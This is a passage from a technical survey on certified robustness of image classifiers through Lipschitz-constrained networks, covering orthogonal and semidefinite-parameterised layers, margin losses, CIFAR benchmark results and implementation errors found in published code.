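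Spectral normalisation, which Miyato and colleagues introduced in 2018, divides each weight matrix by its estimated spectral norm. If the estimate has converged, the layer is 1-Lipschitz. But the division shrinks the smaller singular values too. A matrix with singular values 2 and 1 ends up with 1 and 0.5, so it halves signals in the weaker direction.

Parseval networks, which Cisse and colleagues proposed in 2017, push all singular values towards 1 by adding a penalty for each layer to the loss:

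(β/2) · ‖WᵀW − I‖², the sum of squared entries of the difference from the identity matrix I

With a suitable step size, a gradient step on this penalty alone changes each singular value s to s(3 − s²)/2. A value of 0.5 becomes 0.69, then 0.87, then 0.98. But training takes only a few such steps after each weight update, and the classification loss keeps moving the weights away from orthogonality. The singular values therefore end up near 1, but without a guaranteed upper bound. If each of 20 layers had a norm of 1.05, the product of the norms would be 2.65. One can still certify the network with its measured norms, but assuming L = 1 would be unsound. Layers that are orthogonal by construction avoid this problem.

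### Training on the bound

The certified radius depends on the ratio of margin to L, so limiting L alone is not enough. A constant function has L = 0 but cannot distinguish between classes. Lipschitz-margin training (LMT) therefore accounts for both margin and L in the loss. For a target radius c, it adds √2·c·L to every score except that of the correct class, then applies the usual cross-entropy loss. For example, if the correct class scores 2.0 and the only other class scores 1.2, with L = 1 and c = 0.5, the second score becomes 1.907 and the loss rises from 0.37 to 0.65. Training can reduce this loss by widening the margin or, because the estimate of L is differentiable, by lowering L.

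On the small classifier that Tsuzuku and colleagues analysed, LMT reduced the looseness of the product bound from a factor of about 40 to 1.4. The median certified radius rose from 0.012 to 1.02, slightly more than the median size of the perturbations that fooled the ordinary network (0.97).

They also compared LMT with penalties on a 16-layer residual network for SVHN, a dataset of photos of house numbers. The attack columns give percentage accuracy under perturbations of the stated ℓ2 length.

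| Training | Clean accuracy | Attack, 0.2 | Attack, 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight decay | 98.3 | 72.4 | 21.0 |
| Parseval penalty | 98.3 | 71.4 | 17.9 |
| Spectral norm penalty | 98.3 | 73.7 | 20.4 |
| LMT | 96.4 | 86.9 | 55.1 |

The penalties barely improved robustness here. Tsuzuku and colleagues explain that batch normalisation can undo a penalty on the weights by scaling the signal back up, whereas LMT includes the normalisation layers in L. But the LMT network's median certified radius was only about 0.03, so the product bound was still very loose on a deep network.

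GloRo (globally robust) networks, which Leino and colleagues introduced, turn certification into classification. They add one class, ⊥, meaning "not certified". If j is the class with the highest ordinary score, the new class has the score

s(x, ⊥) = max over k ≠ j of s(x, k) + √2 · L · ε

This is the closest any other class can come to the top score when the input changes by at most ε. If ⊥ has the highest score, the network abstains, and otherwise its prediction is certified. In the running example, ⊥ scores 1.907 at ε = 0.5, which is below the top score of 2.0, so the prediction is certified. At ε = 1, ⊥ scores 2.614 and the network abstains.

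GloRo adds one class, ⊥, whose score is based on that of the strongest rival class. Since ⊥ is never the correct label, ordinary cross-entropy over all the classes penalises both wrong and uncertified predictions. LMT instead raises every rival's score, including those of classes whose boundaries are far away.

The table gives results for CIFAR-10 at an ℓ2 radius of 36/255. BCP uses a separate local Lipschitz bound for each image, and KW is the convex relaxation of Wong and Kolter.

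| Method | Clean (%) | Certified (%) | Seconds per training epoch | Seconds to certify the test set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GloRo | 77.0 | 58.4 | 7 | 0.4 |
| BCP | 65.7 | 51.3 | 48 | 6 |
| KW | 60.1 | 50.9 | 517 | 2,516 |
| Randomized smoothing | 74.1 | 64.2 (probabilistic) | not reported | 36,846 |

Networks with more capacity have since improved substantially on these accuracies, beginning with *Unlocking Deterministic Robustness Certification on ImageNet* (2023). The more lasting result is that one global constant did better than a separate local bound for each image. Leino and colleagues also proved that, in principle, a global constant can certify as much as local constants can. If local constants certify a finite set of points at radius ε, then points with different predictions are more than 2ε apart. One can therefore build a function that rises at the same rate everywhere with distance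 from a boundary halfway between them. The global constant of this function certifies the same points.

Training does not fully achieve this. On CIFAR-10 the GloRo network had a product bound of 15.8. A search for the steepest slope anywhere found 11.0, and the average near test images was 3.7. If 11.0 were the true constant, certified accuracy would be about 64%, so the looseness of the product bound may still be lowering certified accuracy by up to six points.

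### Activations that keep the gradient

GloRo networks did better with a sorting activation than with ReLU. *Sorting Out Lipschitz Function Approximation* (Anil, Lucas and Grosse, 2018) had already explained why. To certify large radii, a 1-Lipschitz network should have scores that change at a rate close to 1 between classes. The gradient of a score passes backward through every layer, and no 1-Lipschitz layer can lengthen it. ReLU shortens it by setting the entries of inactive units to zero. The gradient keeps its full length only if every unit with a nonzero entry is active, and then the network is linear. Anil and colleagues proved that a network whose weight matrices have spectral norms of at most 1, with activations like ReLU, tanh or sigmoid, can have slope 1 almost everywhere only if it is linear.

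The function |x| is an example of the loss. To keep the norms at 1, the first layer of the toy network is scaled to (x/√2, −x/√2) and the output weights are both 1/√2. After ReLU, one hidden unit is |x|/√2 and the other is 0, so the network outputs |x|/2 instead of |x|.

MaxMin, also called MinMax, replaces ReLU by sorting the hidden values in pairs. It maps (a, b) to (max(a, b), min(a, b)), so it only reorders values and leaves the gradient's length unchanged. In the example, the sorted pair is (|x|/√2, −|x|/√2), and output weights of (1/√2, −1/√2), also of norm 1, turn it into |x|. A MaxMin network can therefore compute the toy margin 1.5 − |x| with a product bound of 1, which certifies the full radius of 1.5 at x = 0.

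GroupSort is the general version and sorts groups of any size, while FullSort sorts the whole layer. Anil and colleagues tested these activations on a problem whose best solution has slope 1 almost everywhere and scores 1.00. With 512 inputs and seven layers, ReLU scored 0.49, MaxMin 0.88 and FullSort 1.00. But FullSort is often harder to train, and MaxMin is more common.

The effect also appears in classification, even though classification does not need slope 1 everywhere. Anil and colleagues trained ReLU and GroupSort networks on MNIST with a limit of L = 10. The ReLU network's slopes reached only about 8, while the GroupSort network's came closer to the limit. With tight limits, up to about 10% of the ReLU units were active on every image and so acted as linear units.

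### Losses that enlarge margins

In a network that is 1-Lipschitz by design, L is fixed, and only the margin M of the correct class can improve the certificate. The hinge loss asks for exactly the margin that a radius ε requires:

max(0, √2·ε − M)

It stops pushing once an image reaches the target. Cross-entropy with an offset m and a temperature t is a smooth alternative. With two classes it is

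t · ln(1 + e^((m − M)/t))

Setting m = √2·ε and t = 1 gives the LMT loss, and Prach and Lampert later added the temperature. The slope of the loss shows how strongly training pushes an image's margin up. For ε = 0.5, the offset is 0.707, and the slopes, ignoring their sign, are:

| Margin of the image | Hinge | t = 0.1 | t = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 (correct but not certified) | 1 | 0.998 | 0.647 |
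| 0.8 (just certified) | 0 | 0.283 | 0.477 |
| 2.0 (certified with room to spare) | 0 | 0.000 | 0.215 |

At a low temperature, the loss behaves like the hinge loss and concentrates on images whose margins fall short of the target. At a high temperature, it keeps enlarging margins that are already sufficient. This explains why, as Brau and colleagues write, higher temperatures improve certified accuracy at large radii but reduce clean accuracy more.

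Two newer losses distribute this effort differently. The EMMA loss (efficient margin maximisation), from *Unlocking Deterministic Robustness Certification on ImageNet*, extends GloRo to handle possible adversarial examples from any class at once. Brau and colleagues describe it as giving the classes separate offsets that depend on each image's runner-up, so training enforces the radius against whichever class is close. Logit annealing, which Lai and colleagues introduced in 2025 with the orthogonal network BRONet, puts less weight on images whose margins comfortably exceed the target. Both losses reflect that a 1-Lipschitz network cannot simply scale up its scores, so a larger margin on one image may leave less margin for nearby images.

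### How accurate a 1-Lipschitz classifier can be

In *Pay attention to your loss*, Béthune, Boissin and colleagues (2021) show that limiting L need not limit accuracy in classification, as researchers had often assumed it did. Dividing the scores of any network with Lipschitz constant L by L gives a 1-Lipschitz network that makes the same predictions, because the highest score remains the highest. They also prove that if two classes are separated by some minimum distance, a 1-Lipschitz network exists that makes no errors on them. In one experiment, a 1-Lipschitz network reached 99.96% training accuracy with random labels on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes.

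This settles the question of clean accuracy in principle, but we can infer less from it about certificates. Dividing by L shrinks the margins by the same factor, so the certified radius stays as small as before. Certifying every image at radius ε requires the classes to be more than 2ε apart. Fitting random labels shows that the network can memorise training images, but memorising them does not help it place boundaries correctly for new ones.

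In practice, the loss is part of the difficulty. Suppose two images from different classes are at distance 1. A 1-Lipschitz score f, positive for one class and negative for the other, can give them at best +0.5 and −0.5. Ordinary cross-entropy is then still 0.47 for each, and training can reduce the total loss further only by enlarging margins elsewhere at the expense of these images. Multiplying the scores by τ = 20 inside the loss, equivalent to a temperature of t = 1/20, reduces the loss for each image to 0.00005. In an example where each class had a large and a small cluster of points, a classifier trained with a small τ misclassified the small clusters, as if they were noise.

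Béthune and colleagues therefore attribute part of the poor accuracy in earlier work to the default τ = 1. With a tuned loss, a small 1-Lipschitz network reached 88.2% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 without residual connections, batch normalisation or dropout. Raising τ further shrinks the certificates and makes the network behave like an unconstrained one, which can fit all its training data without generalising. A very small τ maximises the average certificate, counting errors as negative, but the resulting classifier can be wrong almost half the time even when the classes do not overlap.

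Practical layers may not be able to represent every 1-Lipschitz function. Anil and colleagues proved that GroupSort networks can approximate any such function with a single output, but after the first layer their proof limits the sum of absolute weights in each row instead of the spectral norm. The proof places two networks side by side to compute their maximum, and stacking two matrices of spectral norm 1 can produce one of norm √2. *Approximating Lipschitz continuous functions with GroupSort neural networks* (2020) also measures inputs in ℓ2 and uses a mixed norm for weights. Anil and colleagues left open whether GroupSort networks with limited spectral norms are equally expressive.

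According to Brau and colleagues, *Approximation theory for 1-Lipschitz ResNets* (2025) proves that 1-Lipschitz residual networks can approximate any 1-Lipschitz function with one output, even with ReLU. The residual connection restores the slope that ReLU removes. For example, x + 2·ReLU(−x) equals |x|, which has slope −1 or 1 everywhere except at zero. The rule for sums would only give this block a Lipschitz bound of 3, so such networks need a more careful proof that each block is 1-Lipschitz. Brau and colleagues know of no such approximation theorem for networks with several outputs, such as multiclass classifiers.

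For a two-class classifier with a single 1-Lipschitz score f, the certificate at x is |f(x)|, a lower bound on the distance to the decision boundary. The bound is exact when f is the signed distance to the boundary, positive on one side and negative on the other. The toy margin 1.5 − |x| is an example, with boundaries at −1.5 and 1.5. Béthune and colleagues show that among the most accurate classifiers, the signed distance to the ideal boundary gives the largest certificates. But nobody knows the ideal boundary for real images, so training can only approximate this function. An exact distance also makes attacks trivial to find, since one step of length |f(x)| along the gradient reaches the boundary. Even so, no shorter perturbation can change the prediction.

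## Orthogonal and semidefinite-parameterized layers

A square matrix W is orthogonal if WᵀW = I. It preserves the length of every vector, so all its singular values are 1. Orthogonal layers keep a network's Lipschitz constant at 1 throughout training and bring the product of the layers' norms much closer to the true constant.

The product bound is loose when successive layers stretch different directions. For example, suppose one diagonal layer has entries 1 and 0.1 and the next has entries 0.1 and 1. Each has norm 1, so the product bound is 1, but together they shrink every vector by a factor of 10. Orthogonal layers avoid this mismatch because they preserve the length of every vector. A product of orthogonal matrices is orthogonal, and MaxMin activations only reorder values, so a stack of both has slope 1 in every direction.

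A layer with fewer outputs than inputs cannot preserve every length. Luo and colleagues prove that such a layer still has a Lipschitz constant of 1 if WWᵀ = I, but it maps some directions to zero. Every image classifier needs such layers to turn thousands of pixel values into a few scores, so the product of the layers' Lipschitz constants can still be a somewhat loose bound on the network's.

### Why convolutions are harder

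A convolution is also a linear map, but for 64 channels of 32 × 32 values, its matrix has more than four billion entries, nearly all of them zeros or repeats. Training adjusts only the kernel, a small block of weights that the layer applies at every position.

Lai, Huang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss* that orthogonalising the kernel does not make the convolution orthogonal. For example, the kernel (1/√2, 1/√2) has norm 1, but when applied to one-dimensional signals with one channel, it multiplies a constant signal by √2 and turns a signal that alternates between 1 and −1 into zero. The layer's singular values therefore range from 0 to √2. This happens because neighbouring kernel positions overlap, so each input value contributes to two outputs.

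Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) prove in *LipNeXt* that a single-channel convolution with stride 1 and wrap-around edges preserves length only if its kernel has exactly one nonzero entry, equal to 1 or −1. Such a convolution can only shift the image and, if the entry is −1, flip its sign. To do more than this, an orthogonal convolution has to combine several channels.

### Building an orthogonal kernel

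Most methods leave the trainable parameters θ unconstrained and compute the layer's weights from them with a fixed formula that enforces the constraint. Gradient descent updates θ by differentiating through this formula, so the weights still satisfy the constraint after each update, up to numerical error.

For a plain matrix A, one such formula is the Björck iteration:

A ← A(I + ½(I − AᵀA))

The iteration converges to the orthogonal matrix nearest to A. Each step changes the singular values exactly as a step on the Parseval penalty does, but the steps run inside the layer, so the classification loss cannot undo them. According to the technical appendix to *1-Lipschitz Layers Compared* (2024), three steps are often enough in training, while 15 is typical for inference. Stopping early does not invalidate the certificate, because a single step maps any singular value between 0 and 2 to one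 of size at most 1. The resulting layer may therefore shrink some directions, but it does not stretch any.

BCOP (block convolution orthogonal parameterization), introduced by Li and colleagues in 2019, extends this to convolutions. For a k × k kernel, it orthogonalises 2k − 1 matrices with the Björck iteration and uses them to build convolutions of size 1 × 1, 1 × 2 and 2 × 1. A 1 × 2 convolution can preserve length by splitting the channel space into two perpendicular parts, leaving one in place and shifting the other by one pixel. BCOP combines these small convolutions into one kernel at every training step. After training, it stores the kernel, so inference is an ordinary convolution.

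SOC (skew orthogonal convolution, 2021) uses the matrix exponential. If Aᵀ = −A, then

exp(A) = I + A + A²/2! + A³/3! + …

is orthogonal. For a kernel, the transpose swaps input and output channels and flips the kernel spatially, and A² means applying the convolution twice. SOC sets A = θ − θᵀ, scales it to a norm of about 1, and computes five terms of the series in training and twelve at inference. It computes them on each input, so there is no finished kernel to store, and Brau and colleagues single it out as the exception to caching.

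Truncating the series can push the norm above 1. With A = [[0, −1], [1, 0]], the full series is a rotation, but stopping after A² gives a norm of 1.118, after A⁴ 0.994, and after A⁵ 1.0009. Twelve terms leave an error of a few parts in a billion, so padding is a bigger concern at inference. Boissin, Mamalet and colleagues (2025), in *Orthogonium*, note that the proofs for SOC assume circular padding while the code uses zero padding, and that the effect on the Lipschitz constant is hard to determine.

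### Orthogonalising each frequency

The Fourier transform splits an image into waves, and a convolution with wrap-around edges does not mix waves of different frequencies. For an s × s image with c channels, it multiplies the channel values at each of the s² frequencies by a separate complex c × c matrix. The transform preserves length if scaled properly, so the convolution is orthogonal exactly when all these matrices are unitary. In the single-channel example, each matrix is a single number, √2 for the constant signal and 0 for the alternating one.

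Any formula that orthogonalises matrices can therefore be applied to a convolution, one frequency at a time. The resulting kernel is usually as large as the image, so these methods leave it in the frequency domain. After training, they store the small orthogonal matrix for each frequency, but every layer still needs a Fourier transform and its inverse for each input.

The Cayley layer, from Trockman and Kolter in 2021, uses

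W = (I − A)(I + A)⁻¹, with Aᵀ = −A

The Cayley layer needs one matrix inverse per frequency at every training step, although a symmetry of the Fourier transform halves the number, to 512 for a 32 × 32 image. The resulting layer is orthogonal up to rounding error. However, Luo and colleagues note that the Cayley formula cannot produce an orthogonal matrix with an eigenvalue of −1. In two dimensions, it can produce rotations arbitrarily close to a half turn, but not the half turn itself.

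LOT (layer-wise orthogonal training, 2022) computes V(VᵀV)^(−1/2), the orthogonal matrix nearest to V, using ten Newton steps per frequency in both training and evaluation. Lai and colleagues found that the Newton steps can fail when V is nearly rank-deficient, even in 64-bit arithmetic. Using a standard random initialisation instead of the identity was enough to produce a non-orthogonal layer.

BRO (block reflector orthogonal layer), which Lai and colleagues introduced, needs no iteration:

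W = I − 2V(VᵀV)⁻¹Vᵀ

The product V(VᵀV)⁻¹Vᵀ projects a vector onto the space spanned by V's columns. Subtracting this projection twice gives W = I − 2V(VᵀV)⁻¹Vᵀ, which reverses the part of the vector in that space and leaves the rest unchanged. For example, V = (1, 1)ᵀ gives W = [[0, −1], [−1, 0]], which reverses (1, 1) and keeps (1, −1). V has fewer columns than rows because a square V would always give W = −I, and this also makes the matrix to invert smaller than in the Cayley transform.

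A single BRO matrix has only the eigenvalues 1 and −1, so it cannot be a general rotation, though two in a row can. Lai and colleagues found no loss of accuracy from this restriction in deep networks. They also pad each image with zeros so that opposite edges don't mix, then cut the padding off the output. This lowers the norm slightly, but the certificate remains valid.

Dense layers can also use the Cholesky method, which Lai and colleagues credit to *A Recipe for Improved Certifiable Robustness* (Hu, Leino and colleagues, 2024). It factorises WWᵀ into LLᵀ, with L lower triangular, and uses L⁻¹W as the layer. Implementations add a small multiple of the identity to WWᵀ before factorising, for stability, which again makes the layer's norm slightly below 1.

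### Bounding the norm without orthogonality

Prach and Lampert (2022), in *Almost-Orthogonal Layers for Efficient General-Purpose Lipschitz Networks*, rescale the weights just enough to guarantee a norm of at most 1. Their layer, AOL, is

W = θD, where D is diagonal and Dᵢᵢ = (Σⱼ |θᵀθ|ᵢⱼ)^(−1/2)

For θ = [[1, 1], [0, 1]], θᵀθ = [[1, 1], [1, 2]], whose rows add up to 2 and 3. AOL therefore divides the columns of θ by √2 and √3:

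W = [[0.707, 0.577], [0, 0.577]]

The singular values of W are 1 and about 0.41. The singular values of θ are 1.62 and 0.62, so dividing θ by its spectral norm would give 1 and 0.38. AOL gets only slightly closer to orthogonality here, but if the columns of θ are perpendicular, θᵀθ is diagonal and W is exactly orthogonal. Training can therefore move W towards orthogonality, and Prach and Lampert report that the learned matrices end up close to it. For a convolution, AOL computes the sums by convolving the kernel with itself. After training, it stores the rescaled kernel.

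To see why the norm never exceeds 1, let T be the diagonal matrix of the row sums. In the example,

T − θᵀθ = [[1, −1], [−1, 1]]

and for any vector u, uᵀ(T − θᵀθ)u = (u₁ − u₂)², which is never negative. A matrix with this property is called positive semidefinite. T − θᵀθ always has it, because each diagonal entry is at least as large as the sum of the absolute values of the other entries in its row. Since D = T^(−1/2), it follows that W = θD lengthens no vector.

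CPL, the convex potential layer, comes from *A Dynamical System Perspective for Lipschitz Neural Networks* (2021) and builds the activation σ into a residual layer:

y = x − (2/‖W‖²) · Wᵀσ(Wx + b)

This is a gradient descent step on a convex function, with the largest step size that never moves two points further apart. For a single input with W = 1, b = 0 and a ReLU activation, it computes x − 2·ReLU(x) = −|x|, the negative of the residual block that computes |x|.

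CPL estimates ‖W‖ by power iteration during training and can store the result for inference. In the one-input case, if the iteration stops early and the estimate is 5% too low, the steepest slope is about −1.22.

### The semidefinite condition

*A Unified Algebraic Perspective on Lipschitz Neural Networks* (2023) introduced SLL, the "SDP-based Lipschitz layer", which replaces CPL's single norm with a separate scale for each hidden unit. SDP stands for semidefinite programming. The layer is

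y = x − 2W T⁻¹σ(Wᵀx + b), with T diagonal and T − WᵀW positive semidefinite

The proof that it is 1-Lipschitz uses one fact about ReLU. When its input changes by Δz, its output changes in the same direction and by no more, so Δh·Δz ≥ Δh². Suppose x changes by Δx, and write u = T⁻¹Δh. Then

‖Δx‖² − ‖Δy‖² = 4·uᵀΔz − 4·uᵀWᵀWu ≥ 4·uᵀ(T − WᵀW)u ≥ 0

The output never changes by more than the input. Any diagonal T that meets the condition will do. CPL is the case T = ‖W‖²·I. SLL uses the row sums from AOL with an adjustable positive weight qᵢ for each hidden unit:

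Tᵢᵢ = Σⱼ |WᵀW|ᵢⱼ · qⱼ/qᵢ

Several of the linear layers satisfy the same condition with different choices of T. AOL is W T^(−1/2) with T computed from the row sums. Spectral normalisation uses the same formula with T = ‖W‖²·I, and LOT uses it with T = WᵀW, which makes the condition an equality and the layer orthogonal. SLL becomes BRO's reflection when T = WᵀW and the activation and bias are removed. SLL itself needs a diagonal T, because its proof applies the ReLU inequality to each unit separately.

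Fazlyab and colleagues had used the same inequality in 2019 to estimate Lipschitz constants of trained networks. Their method searches for nonnegative weights on the ReLU inequalities that prove the smallest possible L. In the toy network, where m = 1.5 − ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x), a weight of 2 on each gives

Δx² − Δm² = (Δx − Δh₁ + Δh₂)² + 2Δh₁(Δx − Δh₁) + 2Δh₂(−Δx − Δh₂)

None of the terms on the right can be negative, so |Δm| ≤ |Δx| and L = 1. This is the exact constant, whereas the product of the norms was 2. For a large network the search becomes a semidefinite program whose size grows with the number of neurons. SLL avoids the search by fixing L = 1 in advance and choosing T with a formula.

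The Sandwich layer, from Wang and Manchester in 2023, satisfies Fazlyab's condition in a different way:

y = √2 · AᵀΨσ(√2 · Ψ⁻¹Bx + b)

Here Ψ is a positive diagonal matrix, and a Cayley transform produces A and B such that AAᵀ + BBᵀ = I. Either linear map may have a norm above 1, as long as the whole layer's Lipschitz constant is at most 1. With A = B = 1/√2 and Ψ = 1, the layer is an ordinary ReLU. For convolutions, the Sandwich layer needs two Fourier transforms and two inverse transforms per input.

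### Memory, speed and accuracy in 2024

*1-Lipschitz Layers Compared* (Prach, Brau and colleagues, 2024) tested seven of these layers in one convolutional architecture with the same loss. Each method trained for the same time (2, 10 or 24 hours on one graphics card) rather than the same number of epochs. The last three columns give the number of epochs each method completed in two hours on CIFAR-10, for networks with about 1.6, 25 and 100 million parameters.

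| Layer | Computed from the weights at each training step | Applied to each input | 1.6M | 25M | 100M |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AOL | Kernel convolved with itself | One convolution | 837 | 367 | 83 |
| BCOP | Björck steps and matrix products | One convolution | 127 | 94 | 24 |
| CPL | Power iteration | Two convolutions | 836 | 522 | 194 |
| Cayley | One inverse per frequency | Fourier transforms, one matrix per frequency | 356 | 70 | 17 |
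| LOT | Ten Newton steps per frequency | Fourier transforms, one matrix per frequency | 222 | 11 | not reported |
| SLL | Kernel convolved with itself | Two convolutions | 735 | 353 | 79 |
| SOC | Skew-symmetric kernel and a bound on its norm | Several convolutions | 371 | 201 | 77 |

The methods differ even more in memory use. By the formulas of Prach and colleagues, computing the weights of one 3 × 3 layer on a 32 × 32 image requires storing about 45c² numbers for AOL, 1,500c² for Cayley and 41,000c² for LOT. At inference, Cayley still stores about 57 times as many weights as an ordinary convolution.

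Prach and colleagues ranked 27 CIFAR-10 networks by certified accuracy. The medium and large SOC networks came first, followed by the large and medium CPL networks. LOT's small network came fifth, but its medium network came second to last, probably because it completed so few epochs. The ranking therefore depends on computing speed as well as layer quality. Every method was also tuned for a radius of 36/255, so the ranking is weak evidence of how the methods compare at larger radii.

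One study left out the Sandwich layer because its gradients almost vanished, falling from 0.18 at the last linear layer to 0.0000003 at the first convolution. The problem may depend on the architecture, since others have trained Sandwich networks successfully on CIFAR-100.

### Results on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100

Lai and colleagues, and later Hu and colleagues, collected published results for these layers. The figures below are not the best for every layer; for example, another SOC network, with 40 million parameters, reached 79.1% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 66.5% certified accuracy at radius 36/255. BRONet uses BRO layers and the logit annealing loss. LiResNet limits the spectral norms of its convolutions through the loss and makes its dense layers orthogonal with the Cholesky method, while LipNeXt keeps its matrices orthogonal through the optimiser. The certified columns give percentages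 at each ℓ2 radius. No network in these two tables used generated images.

| CIFAR-10 | Parameters (millions) | Clean | 36/255 | 72/255 | 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cayley | 21 | 74.6 | 61.4 | 46.4 | 32.1 |
| SOC | 27 | 76.3 | 62.6 | 48.7 | 36.0 |
| LOT | 18 | 77.1 | 64.3 | 49.5 | 36.3 |
| CPL | 236 | 78.5 | 64.4 | 48.0 | 33.0 |
| AOL | 136 | 71.6 | 64.0 | 56.4 | 49.0 |
| SLL | 236 | 73.3 | 64.8 | 55.7 | 47.1 |
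| LiResNet | 83 | 81.0 | 69.8 | 56.3 | 42.9 |
| BRONet | 68 | 81.6 | 70.6 | 57.2 | 42.5 |
| LipNeXt | 64 | 81.5 | 71.2 | 59.2 | 45.9 |
| LipNeXt | 256 | 85.0 | 73.2 | 58.8 | 43.3 |

| CIFAR-100 | Parameters (millions) | Clean | 36/255 | 72/255 | 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cayley | 21 | 43.3 | 29.2 | 18.8 | 11.0 |
| SOC | 27 | 47.8 | 34.8 | 23.7 | 15.8 |
| LOT | 18 | 48.8 | 35.2 | 24.3 | 16.2 |
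| CPL | 236 | 47.8 | 33.4 | 20.9 | 12.6 |
| AOL | 136 | 43.7 | 33.7 | 26.3 | 20.7 |
| SLL | 236 | 47.8 | 36.7 | 28.3 | 22.2 |
| Sandwich | 26 | 46.3 | 35.3 | 26.3 | 20.3 |
| LiResNet | 83 | 53.0 | 40.2 | 28.3 | 19.2 |
| BRONet | 68 | 54.3 | 40.2 | 29.1 | 20.3 |
| LipNeXt | 64 | 53.3 | 41.3 | 30.5 | 21.8 |
| LipNeXt | 256 | 57.4 | 44.1 | 31.9 | 22.2 |

On CIFAR-10 at 108/255, AOL (2022) still certifies 3.1 points more than the better of the two LipNeXt networks, but its clean accuracy is about ten points lower. Hu and colleagues name AOL as the only exception to LipNeXt's lead, although SLL is also ahead at this radius in their table. SLL's lead may be larger than the table shows, because the 2024 technical appendix lists 51.3% instead of 47.1% for the same SLL network. On CIFAR-100 at 108/255, SLL ties with the larger LipNeXt network, but its clean accuracy is almost ten points lower.

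The large-radius advantage probably comes more from training than from the layers. Prach and Lampert trained AOL with their temperature loss, which can favour large radii over clean accuracy. Lai and colleagues later compared seven kinds of layer in the LiResNet architecture, training them all with the same loss and four million extra images from a diffusion model. In that comparison, SLL had no advantage at any radius.

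| Layer, CIFAR-10 with generated images | Number of these layers | Clean | 36/255 | 72/255 | 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LOT | 2 | 85.7 | 76.4 | 65.1 | 52.2 |
| Cayley | 6 | 86.7 | 77.7 | 66.9 | 54.3 |
| Cholesky | 6 | 85.4 | 76.6 | 65.7 | 53.3 |
| SLL | 12 | 85.6 | 76.8 | 66.0 | 53.3 |
| SOC | 12 | 86.6 | 78.2 | 67.0 | 54.1 |
| Spectral norm limited by the loss | 12 | 86.7 | 78.1 | 67.0 | 54.2 |
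| BRO | 12 | 87.2 | 78.3 | 67.4 | 54.5 |

BRO leads in every column, but all seven layers are within about two points of each other at 36/255. LOT is that close with only two layers, the most that fitted in memory. Using generated images matters far more than the choice of layer, since BRONet's certified accuracy was 70.6% without them. Exact orthogonality also seems to matter little for accuracy, because the layer that only limits its norm through the loss is 0.2 points behind BRO. This may be partly because training makes the looser layers nearly orthogonal anyway, as Hu and colleagues report for AOL, CPL and SLL. With generated images, a LipNeXt network of 512 million parameters now reaches 92.7% clean accuracy and 81.7% certified accuracy at 36/255.

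### Orthogonium and errors in the code

Much of the code for these layers is scattered across individual papers' repositories, and many versions support only plain 3 × 3 convolutions. Orthogonium, a PyTorch library by Boissin and colleagues, collects these layers behind one interface. For dense layers, it includes the Björck, exponential, Cayley and Cholesky methods and a QR decomposition. Its default convolution extends BCOP to support strides (skipping positions), dilation (spreading the kernel out), separate channel groups and transposed convolutions. Training on ImageNet with this layer takes at most 13% longer than with ordinary convolutions.

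The library also changes some of the original methods. Its SOC layer computes the kernel's exponential once per update instead of once per input. The resulting kernel is larger, which limits the speedup, but training needs less memory. Its AOL layer can repeat the rescaling for a tighter bound, and its SLL layer supports strides and changes in the number of channels. A Sandwich layer without Fourier transforms is still in development.

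Boissin and colleagues test each linear layer by writing out its full matrix for 8 × 8 images and computing the singular values. For activations and residual blocks, they measure the slopes at sampled inputs. These tests exposed an error in the original code for the Householder activation, an alternative to MaxMin that reflects pairs of values. A missing factor of 1/√2 gave the activation a Lipschitz constant of √2 instead of 1. In a network with ten such activations, the product bound on the Lipschitz constant would be 32, so a certificate that assumed L = 1 could be badly wrong.

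Prach and colleagues found a similar fault in ECO, another orthogonal convolution based on the Fourier transform. In a 1-Lipschitz network, the outputs for a batch of images cannot spread further apart from one layer to the next, but with the published ECO code they did. Prach and colleagues used power iteration to confirm that individual layers had Lipschitz constants other than 1, and excluded the method.

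A network can pass such tests and still have an inexact certificate. Orthogonium's tests allow singular values to differ from 1 by up to 0.0001 for most methods and 0.005 for some. Over 20 layers, norms of 1.005 could compound to a Lipschitz constant L of 1.10, and a certificate that assumed L = 1 would then overstate the radius by 10%.

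## Networks certified by construction against ℓ∞ perturbations

A network that is 1-Lipschitz in ℓ2 also gives a certificate for ℓ∞ balls, but a weak one. If all d values of an input change by ε, the input moves a Euclidean distance of ε√d. An ℓ2 certificate of radius r therefore covers ℓ∞ perturbations only up to r/√d. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so its certified ℓ∞ radius is about 55 times smaller than its ℓ2 radius.

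Certifying an ℓ∞ radius of 2/255 thus requires an ℓ2 radius of 111/255, and certifying 8/255 requires 1.74. An ℓ2 distance of 1.74 is enough to turn a black pixel white, since that changes three colour values by 1 each (√3 ≈ 1.73). The network would have to withstand this change to any pixel, although the ℓ∞ ball allows no colour value to change by more than 8/255. Converting from ℓ2 also certifies fewer images at the smaller radius. AOL certified 49.0% of CIFAR-10 images at an ℓ2 radius of 108/255, which covers an ℓ∞ radius of just under 2/255, while De Palma's bound-trained networks certify 64.4% at 2/255.

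Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Certifying L-infinity Robustness using Neural Networks with L-inf-dist Neurons*, cite several proofs that randomized smoothing cannot give useful ℓ∞ certificates beyond a radius of a constant times 1/√d, where 1/√d is 4.6/255 for CIFAR-10. They therefore designed a neuron specifically for the ℓ∞ norm.

### A neuron that measures distance

Instead of a weighted sum and an activation, the ℓ∞-distance neuron computes how far its input x is from a trainable vector w:

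u(x) = ‖x − w‖∞ + b = max over i of |xᵢ − wᵢ| + b

If each xᵢ changes by at most ε, then each difference |xᵢ − wᵢ| changes by at most ε, and so does the largest of them. This holds for every neuron in a layer, so each of the layer's outputs changes by at most ε. The same argument applies to every later layer, so the whole network is 1-Lipschitz in ℓ∞, whatever its weights are.

A perturbation of size ε can lower the top score by at most ε and raise any other score by at most ε, so the certified radius is half the gap between the top two scores.

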